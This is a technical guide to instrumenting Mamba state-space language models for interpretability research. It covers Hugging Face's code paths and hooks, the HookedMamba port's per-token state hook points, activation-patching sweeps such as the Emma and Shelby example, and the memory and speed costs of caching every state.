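Many researchers load Mamba through Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library of models, which has its own Mamba layer (Hugging Face, 2024). The July 2026 version can compute the recurrence in six ways, and the choice depends on the hardware, the installed packages and the model's mode.

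The layer uses fast kernels if all five of the official functions it needs are available, its weights are on an NVIDIA GPU, and no other tool is tracing the model (recording its operations, for example to compile or export it). Otherwise, it runs a method called `slow_forward`.

| Situation | Code that runs | Where h exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fast kernels, training mode, no cache | mamba_inner_fn | Nowhere |
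| Fast kernels, whole text in evaluation mode | selective_scan_fn | After the last token |
| Fast kernels, one new token | selective_state_update | In the cache after every token |
| slow_forward, training mode, use_mambapy=True, no cache | pscan from mamba.py | One tensor with all states |
| slow_forward while tracing, use_associative_scan=True, no cache, PyTorch 2.9 or later | PyTorch's associative_scan | One tensor with all states |
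| slow_forward in all other cases | Python loop | One state at a time |

Like `pscan`, PyTorch's `associative_scan` merges pairs of updates in parallel. The code uses it only while tracing, so it never runs in an ordinary forward pass. The layer ignores the mamba.py option if the fast kernels are available, and in evaluation mode `slow_forward` runs the Python loop whether or not the option is on. Hugging Face's documentation describes the option as a fallback for training and suggests the plain loop where memory is limited.

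The mode also determines which hooks fire on the fast path. In evaluation mode, the layer calls `in_proj`, `x_proj` and `out_proj` as modules, so a researcher can record x, B, C and the gated output with ordinary hooks. In training mode without a cache, the layer passes the weights of `x_proj` and `out_proj` to `mamba_inner_fn`, so hooks on those two modules don't fire. A researcher who switches the model to training mode, perhaps to train a steering vector, can therefore lose some of the recorded activations without seeing an error. In `slow_forward`, hooks on all five modules fire when the model processes a whole text, but the hook on `conv1d` doesn't fire when the model continues from a cache.

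If any of the five functions is missing when a program builds the model, the code logs a warning that the fast path is not available. This warning doesn't reliably show which path runs. The code checks only whether the functions exist, so a model on the CPU with the kernels installed runs the slow loop without any warning. With use_mambapy=True, the warning names the mamba.py backend, even though a model in evaluation mode will use the Python loop.

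Uninstalling the official package may no longer be enough to force the slow path. According to the January 2025 version of Hugging Face's *modeling mamba*, users had to install the fast path from the official repositories. The 2026 code can also load kernels through a separate Python package named kernels. Kernels-community's *mamba-ssm* hosts the source of Mamba's scan kernel on Hugging Face's site so that it can be loaded this way.

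A more dependable method is to replace the forward function of each layer:

```
for block in model.backbone.layers:
    block.mixer.forward = block.mixer.slow_forward
```

This works on a GPU, and the researcher can apply it to just one layer if needed. To read or change h, the researcher has to assign an edited copy of `slow_forward` instead, adding a line after the one that updates `ssm_state`. Unlike `selective_scan_ref`, `slow_forward` also computes B̄ as a separate tensor. The replacement is unnecessary on a computer without a supported GPU, which runs the readable path anyway. This includes most laptops, since *mamba-ssm 2.3.2.post1* lists Linux and an NVIDIA GPU among its requirements, with extra steps for AMD cards.

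In its May 2024 documentation, Hugging Face invited contributions to make the slow path faster and warned that the path was "not very stable for training".

### Measured speeds

No published benchmark appears to cover all of these versions. The README of mamba.py graphs the training time of a single Mamba layer for the official CUDA implementation, `pscan` and a sequential loop. The ratio of 2.5 for the sequential Triton kernel comes from the mamba-triton project.

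The mamba-triton repository includes a benchmark script, though its author doesn't say whether the ratio comes from it. The script times 100 forward and backward passes of a single scan, with a batch of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, 1,024 channels and 16 state entries per channel. Each pass computes about a billion state values. The script uses 16-bit inputs and doesn't specify the GPU. It also imports the Python loop and `pscan` but times only the sequential Triton kernel and the official kernel.

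The comparison also favours Triton slightly. In this repository, the function that calls the official kernel rearranges four input tensors in memory, because the kernel expects the token dimension last, and then rearranges the output. The measured time includes all five copies. A Mamba layer that already stores its tensors in the right order wouldn't need them, so the official kernel's advantage may be larger than a factor of 2.5.

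The slowdown from a Python loop needs to be measured separately from the 20 to 40 times speedup that Gu and Dao report for fusing the steps, because the loop also adds launch overhead for every token.

The number of launches gives a rough ranking. The table shows it for mamba-370m and a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Version | Sequential work on the GPU | States at every token | How to make later tokens respond to a change in h_t |
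|---|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel | 48 kernel calls | No | Not possible within a scan |
| selective_scan_ref and mamba-minimal | 49,152 loop steps | One at a time | Replace h in the loop |
| mamba.py with pscan | About 960 rounds | One tensor per layer | Set Ā_t and B̄_t x_t before the scan |
| mamba-triton, sequential kernel | 48 kernel calls | In a buffer | Split the scan at token t |
| Hugging Face's Python loop | 49,152 loop steps | One at a time | Replace h in the loop |

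Researchers who need actual times have to measure them on their own GPU, at the text length and batch size they plan to use. For a fair measurement, they need to run each version a few times before starting the clock, since Triton compiles a kernel on its first call. They also need to call `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before reading the clock, because PyTorch returns control to Python before the GPU has finished.

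### How closely the versions agree

The fused kernel and a Python loop don't produce identical numbers. The kernel merges updates in a different order, which affects floating-point rounding. The build script in Ali and colleagues' copy of Mamba also compiles the kernel with an option that replaces functions such as the exponential with faster, less exact ones.

The tests in the same copy, which check the kernel against `selective_scan_ref`, permit a difference with a fixed part and a part proportional to the value:

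| Number format | Fixed part | Proportional part | Active in the full-scan test |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.002 | 0.06 percent | Yes |
| float16 | 0.005 | 0.3 percent | No |
| bfloat16 | 0.05 | 3 percent | No |

The file sets error limits for both 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, but the lines that would run those cases are commented out. Only the single-token kernel has active 16-bit tests. In bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values than float16 but keeps fewer digits, the kernel's state may differ from the reference by up to 0.05 plus 1 percent of the reference value.

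The full-scan test also uses a tiny layer with 4 channels and 8 state entries. Its random values of A lie between −0.5 and 0, and its Δ between 0.69 and 1.31. Mamba starts training with Δ at 0.1 or less, so each token adds far more to the state in this test than in a newly initialized model. The fixed part of the tolerance can hide errors in smaller contributions. With Δ = 0.001, B = 1 and x = 1, a token adds 0.001 to the state, and a kernel that lost this contribution completely would still pass. Passing the test shows that the kernel implements the right recurrence, but it is weak evidence that small states are accurate.

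Not all of the tests check gradients automatically. The full-scan test compares the gradients for all inputs, allowing up to ten times the fixed tolerance for Δ. The test for mamba_inner_fn, which the released layer uses by default, prints the differences between gradients, but all its gradient checks are commented out. mamba-triton's test also prints the largest differences, and the user has to judge whether they are acceptable.

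In half precision, the readable versions also differ from each other. `selective_scan_ref` converts delta to 32 bits before adding the bias, and the fused kernel also adds the bias in 32 bits. Hugging Face's `slow_forward` calls dt_proj as a module, which adds the bias in the model's own format. Suppose the sum is near −6.9, which corresponds to Δ = 0.001. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of this size are 0.031 apart, so rounding can move the sum by up to 0.016 and Δ by 1.6 percent. A token that changes the sum by less than that may not change Δ at all. If every Δ were 1.6 percent too large, a contribution that should have shrunk to 13.5 percent would shrink to 13.1 percent. The rounding errors usually have different signs and partly cancel out, but the slow path's state still differs slightly from the fast path's.

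Differences of this size rarely change which token the model predicts. But they matter in activation patching, where replacing one state entry may change an answer's score by only a few hundredths. If the original run uses the fused kernel and the patched run uses a Python loop, the measured effect includes the difference between the two programs. Both runs should use the same code path and number format. As a check, the researcher can replace h_t with its own unchanged value, which should leave the output exactly the same. Any difference comes from the instrumentation.

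The number format of the model's output also limits how small an effect can be measured. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so an effect of 0.03 either disappears or shows up as 0.125. In float16, the spacing is 0.016. For small effects, loading the whole model in float32 is safer. This doubles the memory for the weights but removes most of the disagreement between the fast and readable paths.

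## 2024: HookedMamba, a port with a hook on every state

In spring 2024, Danielle Ensign (Phylliida on GitHub) published MambaLens, a Python package, so that researchers don't have to edit the scan loop by hand. Its main class, HookedMamba, rewrites Mamba in plain PyTorch. The class's forward pass runs the recurrence token by token, as `selective_scan_ref` does, and has a hook point where the state changes. Researchers can read or replace any h_t by giving its layer number and token position.

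Ensign describes the package as a port of TransformerLens. HookedMamba has the same methods as HookedTransformer, that library's main class, so people who already work with TransformerLens have little to learn:

```
from mamba_lens import HookedMamba
model = HookedMamba.from_pretrained("state-spaces/mamba-370m", device="cuda")
logits, activations = model.run_with_cache("Hello World")
```

Here `activations` is the activation cache, which includes the state of all 48 layers after every token. The package depends on TransformerLens, PyTorch and two small helper libraries. It can use Mamba's compiled kernels but doesn't require them.

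### Why Ensign rewrote the model

TransformerLens' pass-through modules are instances of a class called HookPoint, each named for its position in the model, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. A HookPoint works only where the model's code passes a value through it, and the released Mamba layer has no HookPoint calls.

A wrapper around the official layer could have recorded the layer's input and update and recovered the states with extra kernel calls, but unlike Ensign's rewrite, it couldn't have replaced a state in the middle of a scan. Ensign's README doesn't compare the two approaches.

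Researchers who use a port study a copy of the model, so any error in the copy becomes an error in their results. Each new architecture also needs its own port. TransformerLens' later Mamba support instead wraps Hugging Face's model, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba module*.

### The hook points in order

The table lists the hook points for mamba-370m in the order the code reaches them. Shapes are for one text of L tokens. Every tensor except hook_A also has a leading batch dimension.

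| Group | Hook point | Shape | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | hook_embed | L × 1024 | The embedded tokens, before the first layer |
| | hook_resid_pre | L × 1024 | The residual stream before the layer |
| | hook_layer_input | L × 1024 | A copy of it that only this layer uses |
| | hook_normalized_input | L × 1024 | The copy after normalization |
| Projections | hook_skip | L × 2048 | The gate z, before SiLU |
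| | hook_in_proj | L × 2048 | The half that goes to the recurrence |
| | hook_conv | L × 2048 | The convolution's output, without the surplus positions |
| | hook_ssm_input | L × 2048 | x, after SiLU |
| State | hook_h_start | 2048 × 16 | The initial state, which is zero |
| Coefficients | hook_delta_1 | L × 64 | The 64 numbers from which the layer computes Δ |
| | hook_delta_2 | L × 2048 | Δ before softplus, with the bias |
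| | hook_delta | L × 2048 | Δ |
| | hook_A | 2048 × 16 | A |
| | hook_A_bar | L × 2048 × 16 | Ā |
| | hook_B | L × 16 | B |
| | hook_B_bar | L × 2048 × 16 | B̄ |
| | hook_C | L × 16 | C |
| State | `hook_h.{t}` | 2048 × 16 | h after token t, one hook point per token |
| Output | hook_y | L × 2048 | C_t h_t for every token |
| | hook_ssm_output | L × 2048 | C_t h_t + D x_t |
| | hook_after_skip | L × 2048 | The same after the gate |
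| | hook_out_proj | L × 1024 | The layer's update |
| Residual stream | hook_resid_post | L × 1024 | The residual stream after the layer |
| | hook_norm | L × 1024 | The final normalized vector, after the last layer |
| | hook_logits | L × 50,280 | The score of every possible next token |

The README's headings give the last dimension of hook_delta and hook_delta_2 as 64. The code beside them produces 2048, one step size per channel, and the table uses that value.

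The full name of a hook point inside a layer includes the layer's number, counted from zero. For example, `blocks.3.hook_h.2` is the state of the fourth layer after the third token. Each layer has 21 fixed hook points and one more per token. With a 20-token text, the whole model has 1,971 hook points, including three outside the layers.

Some of these names are easy to misread. The official in_proj produces 4096 numbers per token, while hook_in_proj receives 2048, because the gate has its own hook point. The y of earlier sections, which the fused kernel computes before the gate, corresponds to hook_ssm_output, whereas hook_y leaves out the D x_t term. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which used the port, refers to the layer's update as hook_out_proj, hook_proj_out and hook_layer_output, but the README lists only hook_out_proj.

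hook_resid_pre and hook_layer_input hold the same numbers but have different effects when a researcher changes them. An edit at hook_resid_pre changes both the layer's input and the residual stream to which the layer adds its update, so every later layer also receives the edited vector directly. At hook_layer_input, the code first copies the tensor, and the edit affects only what this layer computes. Because copying takes time, the code does it only when a hook is attached.

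Researchers can test how a token affects the state by changing the coefficients separately. Changing hook_delta at one position affects both how much of the previous state the layer keeps and what it writes, while changing hook_B_bar affects only what it writes. Setting Ā_t to 1 and B̄_t to 0 leaves the state unchanged at token t, but the D x_t term still reaches the output.

Edits to hook_A may have no effect, because the README's code stores the hooked value in a local variable called `A` but then computes Ā from `self.A`. A researcher can check whether the installed package does the same by comparing hook_A_bar before and after an edit, or can avoid the problem by editing hook_A_bar directly.

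### The weights, split and renamed

Mamba's released weights combine several projections in one matrix. HookedMamba separates them, so that each intermediate value has its own weights:

| Official weights | Shape | In HookedMamba | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| in_proj | 4096 × 1024 | in_proj and skip_proj | 2048 × 1024 each |
| x_proj | 96 × 2048 | W_delta_1, W_B and W_C | 64 × 2048, 16 × 2048 and 16 × 2048 |
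| dt_proj | 2048 × 64, with bias | W_delta_2 | The same |
| D | 2048 | W_D | The same |

The split doesn't change the result, because each row of a matrix produces one output number independently of the other rows. For instance, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6) gives 17 and 39, and so does multiplying each row by the vector separately. In their introduction, *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, Danielle Ensign and Gonçalo Paulo explain that the original joins the matrices because one combined multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

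HookedMamba's hook points could have received slices of one combined output, so separate matrices are mainly useful for studying the weights themselves. For example, a researcher can analyse or zero W_B without touching the weights that determine Δ and C.

The package converts weights to and from the official format, so someone who edits or trains a HookedMamba can export the result and run it with the fast kernels. For a model outside the Hugging Face collection, the user passes in the original configuration and weights. The README's sample configuration sets the convolution width to 2, but mamba-370m uses 4, so copying the sample for that model would give a convolution of the wrong size.

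### One hook point per token

TransformerLens models create their hook points when a program builds the model, and each hook point gets a fixed name. That doesn't work for h, because the number of states depends on the length of the text.

Ensign could have avoided this with a single hook point for h, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. If the code stacked all the states into one tensor after the loop, an edit would come too late, as with the output of `pscan`. If the code called the same hook point at every step, a patch would take effect, but each state would be cached under the same name and overwrite the previous one. A hook function would also have to count its calls to identify the current token.

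HookedMamba uses a class called InputDependentHookPoint instead. It works as follows:

1. The model's code creates one InputDependentHookPoint, hook_h, in each layer and gives it a function that lists the name endings for a given input. For five tokens, the function returns ".0" to ".4".
2. Before a run, a method called `input_dependent_hooks_context` applies that function to the input and creates one ordinary hook point for each ending.
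3. During the scan, the loop passes the state to hook_h together with the ending for the current token, and hook_h forwards it to the matching hook point.

Simplified, the loop looks like this:

```
for t in range(L):
    h = A_bar[:, t] * h + B_bar[:, t] * x[:, t, :, None]
    h = hook_h(h, postfix=f".{t}")      # h_t, open to changes
    y_t = (h * C[:, t, None, :]).sum(-1)
```

The hook comes before the line that computes y_t, so a patch on h_t also changes the layer's output at token t.

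Users rarely notice this, because `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` open the context automatically. People who call the layers directly, for example to start in the middle of the model, have to open the context before they attach functions to individual states.

Because the hook names contain absolute positions, comparing several texts works only if the relevant words are at the same positions in all of them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had four sentence templates, but for their sweeps over layers and positions they could use only the three in which the people's names are at the same positions.

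### Patching every state: Emma and Shelby

The README demonstrates the state hooks with a pair of prompts that differ in one word:

- The uncorrupted prompt is "Lately, Emma and Shelby had fun at school. Shelby gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Emma".
- In the corrupted prompt, Emma gives the apple, so the right continuation is "Shelby".

The experiment shows which layer's memory, at which token, carries the information that decides between the names. The program first runs the corrupted prompt and caches everything. Then it runs the uncorrupted prompt once for every combination of layer and position, and each time replaces a single h_t with the cached one:

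```
def patch(h, hook):
    return corrupted_activations[hook.name]

for layer in range(48):
    for t in range(L):
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(
            uncorrupted_tokens,
            fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.hook_h.{t}", patch)])
```

The function is short because the hook's name already identifies the layer and the position. A function that makes the same patch on the layer inputs has to select one position from a tensor that covers the whole text.

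To measure the effect, the program subtracts the score (logit) of "Shelby" from the score of "Emma" at the last token. It then rescales this logit difference using the two unpatched runs:

```
effect = 1 − (patched − corrupted) / (uncorrupted − corrupted)
```

An effect of 0 means the model still behaves as it does on the uncorrupted prompt, and 1 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. If the difference is 4 on the uncorrupted prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a patch that lowers it to 1 has an effect of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Effects can also be below 0 or above 1.

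The formula gives misleading scores when the model gets a prompt wrong. If the difference is −1 on the uncorrupted prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, the denominator is negative, and a patch that makes the model more wrong raises the rescaled score, which should mean better performance. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value of the denominator, and replace it with 1 if it is zero, so that a higher logit difference always gives a higher score. But the unpatched run on such a prompt now scores −1 instead of 1, so an average that includes many wrong answers lacks a clear reference point. This should matter little in their experiments, because mamba-370m answers about 96 percent of their prompts correctly.

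The results form a grid of 48 layers by L positions. The two prompts first differ at the ninth of their 13 words. A state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so every patch before the ninth word replaces a state with an identical one and must have an effect of 0. A researcher can skip these positions, which are more than half of the total, or run a few of them to test the instrumentation.

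After the changed word, an effect usually spans several neighbouring positions, because each state still holds some of what the layer stored several tokens earlier. The span starts where the information entered the memory and ends where the layer last used it. In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's sweeps, it continues to the final token.

The README's code is more dependable if the user imports `utils` and turns off PyTorch's gradient recording with `torch.no_grad()`. The last line uses `utils`, which the example doesn't import, so in a new session the program runs the entire sweep and then fails when it draws the plot. With gradient recording on, the grid of results can keep the intermediate tensors of every run in memory.

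### The cost of a sweep

A 20-token prompt, such as the sample in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's appendix, has 48 × 20 = 960 combinations of layer and position. Each combination needs its own run, and each run executes 960 scan steps because HookedMamba loops through the 20 tokens in each of 48 layers. The sweep therefore takes 921,600 steps, plus those in the two unpatched runs.

Each step launches at least four GPU operations: two multiplications, an addition and the product with C. At roughly 10 microseconds per launch, the figure used for the reference loop in the previous section, this takes about 37 seconds. The time grows with the square of the length, since a longer text needs more runs and each run is longer. By the same estimate, 1,000 tokens would take about 26 hours.

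Published experiments multiply this by the number of prompts. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso show state sweeps for five ways of corrupting the prompt, averaged over 80 examples. If each way uses its own 80 examples, the total is 384,000 patched texts. They used one RTX A6000 graphics card.

**Batching** reduces the number of runs. The program runs many copies of the prompt at once, which takes little extra time on a mostly idle GPU, and gives each copy a different patch:

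```
def patch_row(h, hook, row):
    h = h.clone()
    h[row] = corrupted_activations[hook.name][0]
    return h
```

With 20 copies and one such function per position, one run covers all positions of a layer, and the sweep takes 48 runs, or 46,080 steps. In principle, all 960 patches fit into one run of 960 steps. Ā and B̄ then take about 5 GB together while a layer runs, and the output scores take another 3.9 GB. At that size, each step handles 31 million state values, so the arithmetic is no longer negligible. Including one unpatched copy in the batch is also sensible, because results can differ slightly between batch sizes.

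**Restarting from a cached state** avoids recomputing values that a patch can't change. A patch in layer 30 at token 12, for example, can't affect any earlier layer or token, so the program can take those values from the unpatched run. On average, a patched run then computes 24.5 of the 48 layers and 10.5 of the 20 tokens, which reduces the sweep from 921,600 steps to about 247,000.

Skipping the earlier layers in HookedMamba is easy because the model is a plain loop over its layers and the cached hook_resid_pre gives the starting point. Skipping the earlier tokens is harder. The user can supply the cached state through hook_h_start, but the convolution also needs its last three inputs, and the port has no hook point for those. Skipping layers alone saves about half the steps.

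**Gradients** can replace most of the runs with an estimate. As with `selective_scan_ref`, a backward pass gives the derivative of the logit difference m with respect to every h_t at once. The effect of a patch is then approximately

```
m(patched) − m(uncorrupted) ≈ sum of (h_t corrupted − h_t uncorrupted) · ∂m/∂h_t
```

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire grid. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso apply the same idea to the connections between layers, with backward hooks on hook_layer_input. The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with the state. They improve it by averaging the gradient over several partial patches, and report that 5 to 10 are usually enough. A practical approach is to rank all 960 patches by their estimated effects and run the largest ones in full.

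### What the fast kernels turn off

`run_with_hooks` accepts two options that replace slow PyTorch code with compiled kernels. `fast_conv=True` uses the `causal_conv1d` package, which applies the convolution and SiLU together. `fast_ssm=True` uses the official selective scan kernel. With both, on a 20-token text, the GPU runs 48 scan kernels per forward pass instead of 960 loop steps. Ensign's README includes no timings.

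The options disable these hook points:

| Hook point | Disabled by | How to get the value anyway |
|---|---|---|
| hook_conv | fast_conv | Apply conv1d to the value from hook_in_proj |
| hook_delta | fast_ssm | Softplus of hook_delta_2 |
| hook_A_bar | fast_ssm | exp(Δ · A) |
| hook_B_bar | fast_ssm | Δ · B |
| hook_y | fast_ssm | Subtract D x_t from hook_ssm_output |
| hook_h_start | fast_ssm | Always zero |
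| `hook_h.{t}` | fast_ssm | Run the recurrence again |

Inverting SiLU doesn't recover the convolution's output, because different inputs can give the same result. For example, SiLU turns both −0.5 and −2.5 into about −0.19.

The right-hand column helps only with reading. The state hooks are unavailable with fast_ssm because the kernel computes all tokens in one launch, and no Python code runs between updates. The kernel can return the last state, but only after computing the output from it. hook_h_start is also unavailable because the kernel has no argument for an initial state. The hook points on the kernel's inputs, such as hook_B and hook_C, remain.

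The README suggests the two options right after its patching examples, in case those are too slow. The options suit the example that patches layer inputs. If a reader adds fast_ssm=True to the loop over hook_h, the patches are never applied, and the README doesn't mention an error message for this case. The grid would show effects near zero everywhere, which could be mistaken for evidence that the state doesn't matter. The unpatched runs should also use the same options as the patched ones.

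By default, HookedMamba runs the slow loop in all 48 layers, even if the user attaches only one hook to the residual stream. The fast options are therefore worth turning on unless the user needs the values they disable.

### Mamba-2, maintenance and TransformerLens 3

HookedMamba doesn't support Mamba-2. The README doesn't mention it, and the weight conversion relies on matrices that Mamba-2 lacks. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*, Mamba-2 has no x_proj or dt_proj, and its in_proj produces the gate, the recurrence input, B, C and the values for Δ in one output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba2 module* also lists a second normalization inside the layer and a division of the state into heads. Supporting Mamba-2 would require a new scan loop and a new weight conversion.

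The port shows few signs of maintenance. PyPI offered version 0.0.4 in November 2024, and in May 2026 the GitHub repository had 85 commits, no releases and still the same README. The README's instructions install the package from GitHub. Without numbered releases, installations made at different times could contain different code, so a paper that uses the port should state the exact commit.

It is unclear whether the port works with version 3 of TransformerLens. MambaLens lists transformer-lens as a dependency without a version number, so a new installation will normally download the latest version. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, from June 2026, still refers to HookedTransformer and to the HookPoint class in the same place, so the import in the README's example should work. But Ensign's InputDependentHookedRootModule, which manages the state hooks,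 extends TransformerLens' HookedRootModule, and changes to that class could break it. Nobody appears to have published a test of the combination.

Users can test the port in a few minutes by loading mamba-370m, running `run_with_cache` on a short text, and looking for `blocks.0.hook_h.0` in the cache. Replacing one state with its own cached value should leave the scores unchanged, while replacing it with zeros should change them. Comparing the scores with those of Hugging Face's `slow_forward` in float32 also checks the weight conversion. If any of these tests fails, the simplest thing to try is installing a TransformerLens version from spring 2024, when Ensign published the port.

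## The memory cost of storing every state

By default, `run_with_cache` in HookedMamba stores the value at every hook point. For mamba-370m and a 1,024-token text, this takes about 22 GiB of GPU memory in float32, compared with about 1.4 GiB for the model's weights. Most of the cache consists of h, Ā and B̄, which each contain one number for every token, channel and state entry.

### The size of a full cache

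The memory for h is a simple product:

```
bytes = layers × tokens × d_inner × d_state × bytes per number
```

In mamba-370m, one layer's state after one token has 2048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, which take 128 KiB in float32. The states for 1,024 tokens take 128 MiB per layer and 6 GiB across all 48 layers. Phylliida gives Ā and B̄ the same shape, so storing each one adds another 6 GiB.

| Value | Numbers per token | One layer | 48 layers |
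|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2048 × 16 | 128 MiB | 6 GiB |
| Ā | 2048 × 16 | 128 MiB | 6 GiB |
| B̄ | 2048 × 16 | 128 MiB | 6 GiB |
| All other hook points in the layer | Up to 2048 each | 93 MiB | 4.3 GiB |
| Residual stream at one site (included above) | 1024 | 4 MiB | 192 MiB |

Storing h alone takes 6 MiB per token, and storing h, Ā and B̄ takes 18 MiB. For h alone, a 20-token prompt takes 120 MiB, but a batch of 80 such prompts takes 9.4 GiB.

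The model uses little memory for its state because it keeps only the latest one, and caching every state loses this advantage. A transformer with the same width and depth would store two vectors of 1024 numbers per token and layer, or 384 MiB for 1,024 tokens. The cached states take 16 times as much. Their size grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a token-by-token attention matrix grows with the square of the length.

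### Memory the scan uses without a cache

The plain PyTorch versions of the scan need a lot of memory even without caching, because they first build Ā and either B̄ or B̄x for the whole text. For 1,024 tokens, the two tensors take 256 MiB.

PyTorch frees these tensors when the layer finishes, so their memory use doesn't accumulate over the 48 layers, but it does grow with the batch size. With 32 texts of 1,024 tokens, each layer needs 8 GiB for them, and a run can exhaust the GPU's memory even if it stores no activations.

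Caching Ā and B̄ prevents PyTorch from freeing them, so each layer adds another 256 MiB. Leaving them out of the cache saves 12 GiB, but each layer still needs 256 MiB temporarily unless the loop computes the coefficients one token at a time, which needs only 256 KiB.

### Memory for gradients

PyTorch uses memory in a third way if it records the computation for a backward pass. The derivative of a product with respect to either factor depends on the other, so PyTorch keeps both. HookedMamba's loop computes three such products for every token: Ā_t · h_(t−1), B̄_t · x_t and h_t C_t.

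PyTorch keeps Ā, B̄ and every h_t until the backward pass, which takes 384 MiB per layer and 18 GiB for the model. The loop in `selective_scan_ref` can use less memory because it only adds B̄x to the state, and the backward pass doesn't use the operands of an addition. It still keeps Ā and every h_t, which take 12 GiB.

This memory largely overlaps with the activation cache. A cache entry normally points to the existing tensor instead of copying it, so keeping h, Ā and B̄ for both gradients and the cache takes about as much memory as storing them once.

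The recorded tensors stay in memory as long as any output that depends on them does. If a program runs without `torch.no_grad()` and saves the logits from `run_with_cache` in a variable, that variable alone can keep the 18 GiB in memory.

Saving the gradient of every h_t adds another 6 GiB. The gradient estimate of patching effects from the previous section doesn't need to save these gradients, because it only uses one sum for each layer and position. A backward hook can compute this sum when the gradient arrives and then discard the gradient. Together, the sums take 192 KiB. The states of the corrupted run still take 6 GiB, but we can keep them in the computer's main memory.

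The fused kernel needs much less memory for gradients because its handwritten backward function recomputes the states. In lrnnx's copy, `mamba_inner_fn` saves the following for 1,024 tokens:

| Saved tensor | Memory per layer in float32 |
|---|---|
| Output of the input projection, including the gate | 16 MiB |
| y before the gate | 8 MiB |
| Output of x_proj, with separate copies of B and C | 0.5 MiB |
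| State at the end of the chunk, with its decay products | 0.25 MiB |

The total is about 25 MiB per layer, or 1.2 GiB for the model. Setting `checkpoint_lvl` to 0 makes the function also keep Δ and the convolution's output, which adds 16 MiB per layer.

A researcher who needs gradients for only one layer's states can run the loop in that layer and leave the other 47 on the fast path. The backward pass then needs about 1.5 GiB instead of 18 GiB.

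If every layer has to use the loop, PyTorch's `torch.utils.checkpoint` can discard a layer's internal tensors after the forward pass and run the layer again during the backward pass. Between the two passes, the program keeps only the layer's input, which takes 4 MiB. The hooks also run again, so a hook that appends states to a list may store them twice, and a hook that patches a state must make the same change both times.

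### Larger states in Mamba-2 and RWKV

Mamba-2 divides the channels into heads and usually has 128 state entries per channel instead of 16. A comment in vLLM's code describes its states as "typically small" and gives the example of 128 heads × 64 channels × 128 entries. A single state of that size is small, at 4 MiB per layer, but storing one for each of 1,024 tokens takes 4 GiB per layer.

RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, keeps a square matrix for each head. Its state therefore has the shape heads × head size × head size, which vLLM also uses for linear attention. The table compares four released models for 1,024 tokens in float32.

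| Model | Layers | State per layer | h, one layer | h, all layers | Residual stream, one site per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mamba-370m | 48 | 2048 × 16 | 128 MiB | 6 GiB | 192 MiB |
| mamba2-370m | 48 | 32 × 64 × 128 | 1 GiB | 48 GiB | 192 MiB |
| Mamba-Codestral-7B | 64 | 128 × 64 × 128 | 4 GiB | 256 GiB | 1 GiB |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 24 | 32 × 64 × 64 | 512 MiB | 12 GiB | 192 MiB |

In both Mamba versions, the ratio between the last two columns is d_state times the factor by which the layer widens its input (2 in these models). The ratio is 32 for mamba-370m and 256 for the two Mamba-2 models. For RWKV-7, it equals the head size, 64.

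In Mamba-2, all the state entries of a head decay at the same rate, so Ā is one number per head and token and adds almost nothing to the cache. A full cache therefore doesn't triple in size as it does for Mamba. B̄ would still be as large as h if the code stored it in full, but it is the product of two much smaller vectors, which can be stored instead.

### Storing less

Storing every state of mamba-370m over 1,024 tokens takes 6 GiB. The following table shows how much memory the main remedies need instead.

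| What the researcher keeps | Memory |
|---|---|
| All states of one layer | 128 MiB |
| The last state of every layer | 6 MiB |
| All states, in a 16-bit format | 3 GiB |
| 256 random projections of each state | 48 MiB |
| Every 64th state | 96 MiB |
| x, Δ and B, to recompute the states later | 771 MiB |

**Selecting hook points** is the easiest remedy if the researcher already knows which layers or tokens matter. HookedMamba has a separate hook point for each token's state, so a list of names can select tokens as well as layers:

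```
saved = {}
def keep(h, hook):
    saved[hook.name] = h.detach().cpu()

names = [f"blocks.{layer}.hook_h.{L-1}" for layer in range(48)]
model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(n, keep) for n in names])
```

Without `detach()`, each saved state keeps the computation graph that produced it in memory. Ā and B̄ have only one hook point per layer, so selecting tokens means slicing the tensor inside the hook. A PyTorch slice normally shares memory with the full tensor, so saving `A_bar[:, 5].detach()` keeps all 128 MiB in memory, while `A_bar[:, 5].detach().clone()` keeps only 128 KiB. The same applies to saving a single channel of h.

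**Moving states to the CPU** frees GPU memory but doesn't make the cache smaller. If the program moves each layer's states as soon as the layer finishes, the GPU holds only 128 MiB of states at a time. A PCIe 4.0 connection with 16 lanes carries at most about 32 GB per second, so moving all 6 GiB takes at least 0.2 seconds. Copying after every token is much slower because it makes 49,152 separate copies and Python has to wait for the GPU each time. Stacking a layer's states and copying them once avoids most of the waiting.

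**Half precision** halves the memory needed to store the states. The model can continue to compute in float32 while the hook converts only the stored copy. Rounding changes each number by up to 0.05 percent in float16 and 0.4 percent in bfloat16, and numbers above 65,504 don't fit into float16. The rounding errors hardly matter for a plot or a linear classifier trained on the states, but patching a state with its own stored copy no longer reproduces the output exactly. vLLM's *ssd chunk state* keeps Mamba-2's chunk states in float32 by default.

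FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for running language models, can also store states as 16-bit integers. According to its documentation of `selective_state_update`, each channel of a head then gets one float32 scale for all its state entries. If the scale maps the largest entry in a channel to the top of the integer range, an entry a thousand times smaller can be off by 1.5 percent. This format takes about the same memory as float16 but is less accurate for small entries.

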